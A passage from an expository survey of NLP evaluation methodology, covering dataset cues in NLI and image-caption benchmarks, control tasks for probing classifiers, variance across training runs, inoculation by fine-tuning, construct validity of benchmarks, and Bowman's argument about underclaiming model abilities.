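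Feng and colleagues then looked for similar cues in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which is equivalent to correcting 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model misclassified. In one of these items, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment", while the model that also saw "camera" correctly predicted "contradiction". Children near a camera tend to be smiling in SNLI's training data, so the word helps in guessing the label even though "camera" doesn't contradict crying.

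Even a successful baseline doesn't show whether models given the whole item use the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests this by moving a cue within an item without changing the correct answer. If a model's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change.

### The checks on SEA-NLI

*SEA-NLI* took more precautions than most test sets. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under rules that banned several known cues. For example, the hypotheses for one premise could differ in length by at most four words, and a contradiction could not simply add "not". Two models then labelled the pairs: DeBERTa and a simple classifier that used word counts. If either model labelled a pair correctly, GPT-5.2 rewrote the pair under stricter rules. The "normal" set contains pairs that neither model labelled correctly the first time, and the "hard" set contains rewritten ones.

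Besides testing Gemma 3 on the hypotheses alone, the builders tried two rules that require no language model. The first labels the pairs with the most word overlap as entailment, those with a medium amount as contradiction and those with the least as neutral. The second does the same with the length of the hypothesis. The scores are F1 averages, for which random guessing among three equally common labels gives about 33:

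| Rule | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 57.0 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| Hypothesis length | 51.0 | 39.0 | 54.0 |

Each set still has a cue that a very simple rule can use. Filtering lowered the overlap rule's score on the normal set by only three points. A hypothesis-only model can't detect overlap because it doesn't see the premise. The word-count filter would miss it too, since a classifier that adds up a weight for each word can't tell which words the two sentences share.

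The length rule did better on the hard set than it did before filtering. The builders attribute this to the larger share of entailments in that set, so 33 is not the right baseline there. They correctly conclude that length alone is not enough to predict the labels, but a model could combine length with other cues, and this may have raised Gemma's scores when it was given both sentences.

### Captions that a text-only model can reject

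Image-caption tests provide the clearest example of a control that failed. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), partly because Winoground's 400 examples were too few to measure specific abilities. ARO has more than 50,000 items. In its relation test, a model sees a photo and chooses between a true caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and one with the nouns swapped, "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test swaps adjectives, turning a crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door. In two further tests, the model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions.

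The swapped captions use the same words as the true ones, so word counts can't reveal the answer. But grass doesn't eat horses, and a model can reject that caption without looking at the photo. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested this with two models that see only text. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model simply chose the caption with the higher score:

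| ARO test | Chance | Best of 17 CLIP models | Vera | Grammar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 53.9% | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| Attributes | 50% | 63.4% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 74.3% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20% | 52.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |

Both text-only models beat every CLIP model on three of the four tests, and one of them, Vera, did so on all four. In ARO, each pair of captions has only one image, and the true caption is usually the more sensible one, so a model can often choose correctly without using the image. Winoground prevents this by pairing two captions with two images, so that each caption is true of one image. A model that always prefers the more sensible caption therefore gets one image right and the other wrong.

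CLIP scored low on ARO despite the flaw. The flaw matters more for models trained to do better on such tests, because a model that learns to reject odd captions will score higher without learning anything about how captions relate to images.

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove this cue, in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes a false caption for each photo by replacing, swapping or adding something in the true one. Its instructions require the result to be fluent and to make sense. For "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", an older method had produced a fence standing behind a woman. ChatGPT instead wrote that an elephant was standing behind a fence and looking at a woman.
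2. People compare the false captions with the photos and remove any that happen to be true. If ChatGPT changes "child" to "girl", for example, the caption may still fit.
3. A program balances the remaining plausibility and grammar differences.

For the third step, the program calculates how much higher each text-only model $M$ scores the true caption $T^{+}$ than the false caption $T^{-}$:

$$g = M(T^{+}) - M(T^{-})$$

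Each item has two gaps between its true and false captions, one in plausibility and one in grammar. The program sorts the items into a grid by both gaps and keeps equal numbers from opposite cells. Suppose 30 items have true captions that are slightly more plausible and more grammatical, and 10 items have false captions that are better by the same amounts. The program keeps 10 of each, so choosing the more plausible and grammatical caption is right half the time.

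The finished dataset has 7,512 items. Vera scores between 49% and 50% on every type, and the grammar model scores 50%. These scores show that the balancing worked, but they aren't independent evidence that the captions are free of cues, because the program used the same two models to select the items. A different text-only model might still find a pattern.

SugarCrepe also changed the picture of how much training had helped. Earlier researchers had trained CLIP to tell true captions from false ones that a program had generated. Hsieh and colleagues repeated this and tested the models both on false captions made by the older methods and on SugarCrepe:

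| | Replaced words, older method | Replaced words, SugarCrepe | Swapped words, older method | Swapped words, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on true captions | 77.1% | 84.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| CLIP also trained on false captions of the same type | 94.5% | 88.3% | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| People | 95.3% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.5% |

On items with swapped words, training with false captions raised accuracy by almost 26 points on the older kind of test but by only about five on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to recognise the flaws of machine-made captions. The false captions used in training were made by the same method as those in the older test, so they may have resembled that test in other ways.

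Without such training, none of the 17 CLIP models scored above 75% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, although several scored over 95% when the false caption named a different object. One reason may be that CLIP's training rarely requires word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that most models matched captions to photos almost as well when the captions' words were shuffled. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can fully meet CLIP's training objective and still fail to distinguish a caption from its swapped version.

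*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) still reports results on ARO, along with SugarCrepe, for a version of CLIP that learns to fill in hidden words with the help of the image. The model's accuracy on ARO's attribute test rose from 62.7% to 68.5%, well below the 82.6% that Vera scored without seeing the images. The gains on SugarCrepe are better evidence of progress. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 77.1% for relations and from 70.8% to 79.1% for attributes, and the model had not trained on false captions whose flaws it could have learned.

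### Control tasks for probing classifiers

Datasets for probing classifiers need a different check. A probe may score well because it read the information from a model's vectors or because it learned the task from its own training data. In the second case, the vectors only have to identify each word, and the probe can memorize an answer for it. Ettinger and colleagues used a bag-of-words model to check whether their questions could be answered without word order, but that doesn't measure how much a probe can memorize.

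Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure it. In one of their experiments, a probe had to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, a pretrained network from 2018. There were 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random, which it kept in every sentence. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorizing the label of each word. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

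$$\text{selectivity} = \text{acc}_{\text{real task}} - \text{acc}_{\text{control task}}$$

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well with random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo's vectors represent. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made memorizing harder and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most common way of restricting a probe, did not reliably help.

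Selectivity can also change how researchers compare a model's layers. A linear probe for parts of speech had slightly higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may not represent parts of speech better, but only make it easier to identify the word itself, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

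The probes that Ettinger and colleagues used in 2018 also had a hidden layer, but memorizing one label per word would not have helped, because the same noun was the agent in some sentences and not in others.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal model for the task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which removes the need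 to adjust the probe until it is selective.

Researchers still use control tasks and can adapt them to cues other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on internal states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models reasoned step by step. The probes predicted whether copying a state into another run would recover the correct answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state was.

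To rule out the possibility that the probes relied only on position, the researchers shuffled the success and failure labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. Position predicted these labels as well as the real ones, so a probe that used only position would have done no better than its control. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes must therefore have used something in the states besides their position.

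## What a score can and cannot show

Checking a dataset for cues makes its scores more trustworthy, but somebody still has to decide what they mean. Suppose that BERT scores 84% on MNLI. One reader may conclude that it would get about 84% of further MNLI items right, another that it would do about as well on other inference datasets, and a third that it is good at inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat each of these conclusions as an argument. A measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$:

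$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

| Inference | Conclusion about BERT | Additional assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would score about 84% on more items of the same kind. | The items are a large random sample, and nobody used them to build the model. |
| Extrapolation | It would score about 84% on other inference datasets. | Performance stays similar when the data, the exact task or the scoring changes. |
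| Conceptualization | It gets about 84% of inferences right in general. | The task, the items and the scoring represent inference as a whole. |

Each row also needs the assumptions of the rows above it. Ordinary test sets support generalization well. MNLI's development data has 9,815 items from familiar genres, so a score of 84% has a sampling margin of error of only about 0.7 points.

Extrapolating from a score is riskier. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a photo classification test, by the original procedure, models scored 11 to 14% lower, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore think that ImageNet supports conclusions about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere. When language models are tested on sentence structure, even the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

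### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training items and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of them agreed on the label for 93.1% of the items on average.

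They then tested all the versions on HANS. The versions differed most on the non-entailed overlap items, where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
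| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five types | | 5% | 55% | 28% |

Two versions of BERT could therefore have such similar MNLI scores that a user couldn't use them to tell which version they had, even if one version rejected most inferences that swapped the subject and object and the other accepted them all.

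In the original HANS experiments, BERT failed every item that swapped the subject and object, but these results also show that only some versions of BERT do so. The other failures were more consistent across versions. No version scored above 14% on the non-entailed subsequence items or above 24% on the constituent items.

Two training runs of the same model can score differently on a test set even if they would score about the same on an unlimited supply of test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase dataset. For the smaller size, test-set scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for unlimited test items was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from which items happened to be in the test set. The 15% of these runs that scored best on the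 validation data beat the average on the test data by just 0.09 points. For the larger size, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation would remain with unlimited test items.

The variation on HANS must also be real, at least for sentences from these templates. With 5,000 non-entailed overlap items, random choice of items would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, but the standard deviation across the 100 versions of the model was 12 points.

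Suppose two kinds of model are compared on a diagnostic set, and each varies as much between runs as BERT did. With one run of each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $12\sqrt{2} \approx 17$ points, so a 15-point lead would be very weak evidence that one kind is better. Averaging ten runs of each reduces the standard deviation to about 5 points.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, so small accidents determine which one a run reaches. Later work fits this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the networks that did well on the overlap items and those that did badly lie in separate basins. Gradually changing one network's weights into another's makes performance on the task worse unless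 both networks are in the same basin. McCoy and colleagues suggest using networks with a stronger built-in preference for certain rules, or training data that covers more constructions.

All 100 versions also mislabelled the same 526 MNLI items, which account for about a third of each version's errors. Some of the official labels on these items are doubtful. In one item labelled "entailment", both sentences state that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, but the hypothesis attributes this to a report that the premise never mentions. Other items are sound and depend on sentence structure. In one, the premise describes a man who leaves the horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses.

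Comparable figures for the largest current models are hard to find, partly because training even one is so expensive. A published score for such a model usually describes one finished system. That is fine for someone who wants to use that system, but it is much weaker evidence about what the training method tends to produce.

### What a failure can mean

A model may score low on a diagnostic set for several reasons. It may be unable to learn what the set tests, or its training data may never have required it to. It may have misinterpreted the instructions or the answer format, or the official labels may be wrong.

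Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to separate some of these explanations. The name compares the diagnostic items to a small dose of a pathogen. The method has three steps:

1. Test a trained model on its original dataset and on the challenge dataset. The difference between the scores is the gap.
2. Train the model a little further on a small number of challenge items, often a few hundred, and stop when its score on the original development data no longer improves.
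3. Test it again on new items from both datasets.

Liu and colleagues tested ESIM and the decomposable attention model this way on five sets of altered or specially written NLI items by Naik and colleagues (2018). They also tested two other networks on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test.

| Challenge set | What makes it different | Gap after training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Nearly closed | Kept |
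| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Nearly closed | Kept |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | Mostly unchanged | Kept |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | Mostly unchanged | Kept |
| Numerical reasoning | Compares quantities | Closed | Fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the passage | About 60% closed | Fell |

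If the gap closes and the original score holds, Liu and colleagues conclude that the training data caused the gap. ESIM needed only 100 items, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training data, to close over 90% of the gap on the overlap and negation sets. It could hardly have learned a new ability from so few items, but they were enough for it to learn to ignore an irrelevant phrase.

If neither score changes, they conclude that the model has a fundamental weakness. ESIM did not recover on misspelled words even when they gave it access to individual letters. But this conclusion is less secure than the first. A few hundred items may be too few to learn something difficult, and more training would not help if the labels were randomly wrong. The length set is also a poor example, since ESIM's gap there was only 2.5 points to begin with.

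A fall in the score on the original dataset suggests that the two datasets reward conflicting habits. In the numerical set, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules score over 80%, so ESIM could close the gap without doing arithmetic. In Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can learn to ignore the end of every passage, which helps on the altered passages but hurts on the unaltered ones.

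Pretrained models can show the same pattern. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a version of RoBERTa judged whether statements followed from a table. Training it on 100 to 300 altered examples raised its accuracy on the difficult altered items but lowered its accuracy on the original tests.

Even with the most favourable outcome, the model may have learned the challenge set's own cues. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses this concern for question answering. BERT's perfect scores after training on HANS templates, and InferSent's after training on Comparisons, were ambiguous for the same reason. After training the model on one challenge set, it helps to test it on a second set that was built differently.

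The method also needs reasonably balanced labels. Liu and colleagues mention a set of antonym items that are all contradictions, so a model trained on them would learn to always answer "contradiction". SOSWAP, which swaps subjects and objects, would have nearly the same problem.

Researchers can't easily use inoculation on a model they can only prompt. The nearest equivalent is to put a few solved items in the prompt, but on HANS this helped some models and made others much worse. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the incidental demands of a task separately. For example, if a model has to answer in a strict format, researchers can check whether it can produce that format on easy questions, and let it retry after a formatting error.

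Concluding that no model could succeed because every model tested failed is a still bolder inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine it using the example of a contest in which 160 teams used survey data to predict teenagers' life outcomes. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect. They reject the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data covered 4,242 families but had 12,942 variables, and interviews with some of the families revealed influences that the survey had missed.

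The same caution applies to the four networks that failed on HANS in 2019. Their failure was good evidence about the effect of training on MNLI, but much weaker evidence about what neural networks can do.

### What a success can mean

Gardner and colleagues, who introduced contrast sets, write that such sets have "solely negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model doesn't follow the correct rule near a particular test item, but a pass can't confirm that it does. Nobody can label every possible variation of a sentence, so the model may fail on one that the editors left out. Consistency on a contrast set is therefore only an upper limit on how well the model handles the surrounding cases. Gardner and colleagues think this limitation applies equally to ordinary test sets, challenge datasets and adversarial examples.

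They are right if "confirm" means "prove". But a pass can still count as evidence. How much it counts depends on how likely the model would have been to pass without the ability. Suppose that a model either has an ability and passes every test of it, or relies on a shortcut and passes each test with probability $q$. If the results of the tests are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ passes} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1}{q^n}$$

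Passing several tests can be much stronger evidence of the ability than passing one. If the odds start even and $q = 1/2$, five passes raise them to 32 to 1 in favour of the ability.

Independent tests are hard to construct. If a single shortcut is equally likely to work on all five tests or on none of them, five passes raise the odds to only 2 to 1, the same as one pass. This is nearly the case for thousands of items from one template, and for several public datasets if all their items are in a model's training data. Tests are closer to independent when they have different weaknesses. For example, a rule based on word order and the word "less" solves Comparisons but would not help with the expert edits in a contrast set.

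The calculation also allows for only two kinds of model. In practice, a model may handle passives but fail on relative clauses, so it matters how many constructions it gets right. If it fails on a share $f$ of all constructions, and researchers test $n$ constructions chosen at random, it passes them all with probability $(1-f)^n$. This falls below 5% when $f$ is greater than about $3/n$.

For a model that got all 30 HANS templates right, that limit is about 10%. Treating the 30,000 items as independent tests would wrongly lower it to 0.01%. Even the 10% figure assumes that the templates are a random sample of English constructions, but McCoy and colleagues chose them to expose three shortcuts. A perfect score therefore shows mainly that those shortcuts did not determine the model's answers.

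### Construct validity

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. The construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or, in this case, composition, so researchers have to infer it from test scores.

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. They searched 46,114 papers from six major conferences between 2018 and 2024 for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened the 2,189 results, and 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

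| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues found some weakness in almost every paper they reviewed. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, which other researchers define differently. At least 27% of the benchmarks took some or all of their items from whatever data was readily available.

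The judgements behind these figures are somewhat rough. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its search found only 14 papers from 2018 and 2019, when researchers built many of the best-known tests of composition, so its percentages don't describe those tests.

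Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which include defining the construct precisely, measuring its components separately, keeping some items secret and analysing errors. HANS does well on several of the eight because it targets three defined shortcuts, gives separate results for each and compares models with people. It does worst on sampling, since its templates were not meant to be a representative sample of English.

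Freiesleben and Zezulka propose a procedure for judging whether a particular conclusion is justified, which a checklist can't settle. It is based on the educational researcher Michael Kane's work on validity. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw and list the assumptions it needs. They collect evidence for and against each assumption, because the conclusion is only as well supported as the weakest step in the reasoning. They then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

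GPT-4o's score of 82% on HANS probably holds for new sentences from the same templates. Further experiments would be needed to show whether it holds for other tests of semantic role. The score is weakest as evidence that GPT-4o can work out who did what to whom in general, because many HANS items test something else, such as whether an "if" clause is true. A defensible conclusion would be limited to HANS sentences and would report accuracy on each construction.

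Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that this procedure covers what follows from a score but gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" or "composition" means. Freiesleben turns instead to the nomological network, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. A nomological network is a set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable results, and the construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

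Researchers would draw up the network before writing any test items, then compare the scores of many models. Scores on tests of related abilities should correlate (convergent validity), and scores on tests of unrelated abilities should not (discriminant validity). If the results don't fit the network, either the tests or the network must be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

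A theory of composition might predict that models that are good at identifying agents and patients are also good at finding the scope of a negation, even among models with equally large vocabularies. If the two scores were unrelated, a single "composition score" would make little sense.

Freiesleben rejects the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter view that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks nobody yet has good enough evidence of such causes inside language models. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours to internal components, but not broad abilities like reasoning.

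Freiesleben would base the network on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human abilities relate, and revise it where models turn out to differ. People will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense, so the technical meaning should start close to that. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls this kind of top-down approach misguided because models, unlike human test-takers, have memorized much of the internet, and their scores rise predictably with a known number such as parameter count. Kearns would instead derive the capabilities from the scores themselves.

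The usual tool for this is a latent factor model. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of one model's scores, it assumes that

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{L}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ holds the model's levels on a few hidden capabilities, $\mathbf{L}$ records how strongly each test depends on each capability, and $\mathbf{e}$ contains the errors peculiar to each test. Kearns fitted such models to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 varied tasks, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. A standard version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and rose with the models' size. Kearns regards it as a stand-in for size, not a capability.

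Kearns's own version lets the capabilities depend on size and replaces the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve. Three factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first mattered most for simple counting and parsing, the second for tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third for tasks with many steps.

The evidence for this picture is mixed. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns used the new method to predict the strongest models' scores on a task left out when estimating the capabilities. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that does not allow for errors peculiar to each test, but the difference was not statistically significant.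 A factor that rises with size could still be a real ability, since larger models may be better at many things.

There is some evidence against starting from the human theory. In a study Kearns cites, Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort benchmark tasks into the abilities that the theory distinguishes, but they could not get an acceptable fit and ended up with a general factor and one mixed factor. By Freiesleben's reasoning, though, the benchmarks might be at fault. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a middle position and would borrow psychologists' methods without simply giving models tests designed for people.

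All of these proposals require more than one test, and Kearns's results show why correlation between tests isn't enough. Scores on the 19 tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, or 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. If almost every test correlates with every other, two tests of composition will probably correlate too, whether or not they measure composition. To provide evidence that they do, they would have to correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of vocabulary or general knowledge.

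### Old failures cited as current

Most of these cautions guard against overstating what models can do. Bowman (2021), who helped build SNLI and MNLI, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers also often understate it, mainly by citing results on outdated models as if they were current.

The main example is Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang published in 2017. Later papers cited it as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data. By then, newer models had roughly halved the error rates. The last two columns give scores on two versions of the altered passages:

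| Model | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | Altered, first version | Altered, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Analysis also tends to lag behind the models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. Good analysis takes time, but readers end up comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one set of Winograd schemas, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a similar but newer model, scored 96%.

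Test sets built from a model's own errors are a second source of underclaiming. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a set on which it scores zero. The same could be done with a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority on matters of judgement. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of ability. Yet some papers cited low scores on Adversarial NLI as evidence that models ignore negation.

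Bowman's third example is Bender and Koller's (2020) theoretical argument that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between language and something outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but points out that it doesn't predict how a model will behave on tasks that consist entirely of text. A translation system could build a detailed internal model of the world from text alone, use it to interpret every sentence, and still count as having no access to meaning. Tests of composition consist entirely of text, so the argument can't predict their results.

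Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about real problems such as bias. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems.

As a remedy, Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether somebody designed the test to make that model or a similar one fail. By this rule, "neural networks fail on HANS" should read "BERT and three weaker networks, trained on MNLI, failed in 2019 on a test built to expose their likely shortcuts". Bowman proposes no matching rule for successes, because when a model passes a test, its developers will repeat the test on their next model anyway, while few people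 check whether an old failure still occurs.
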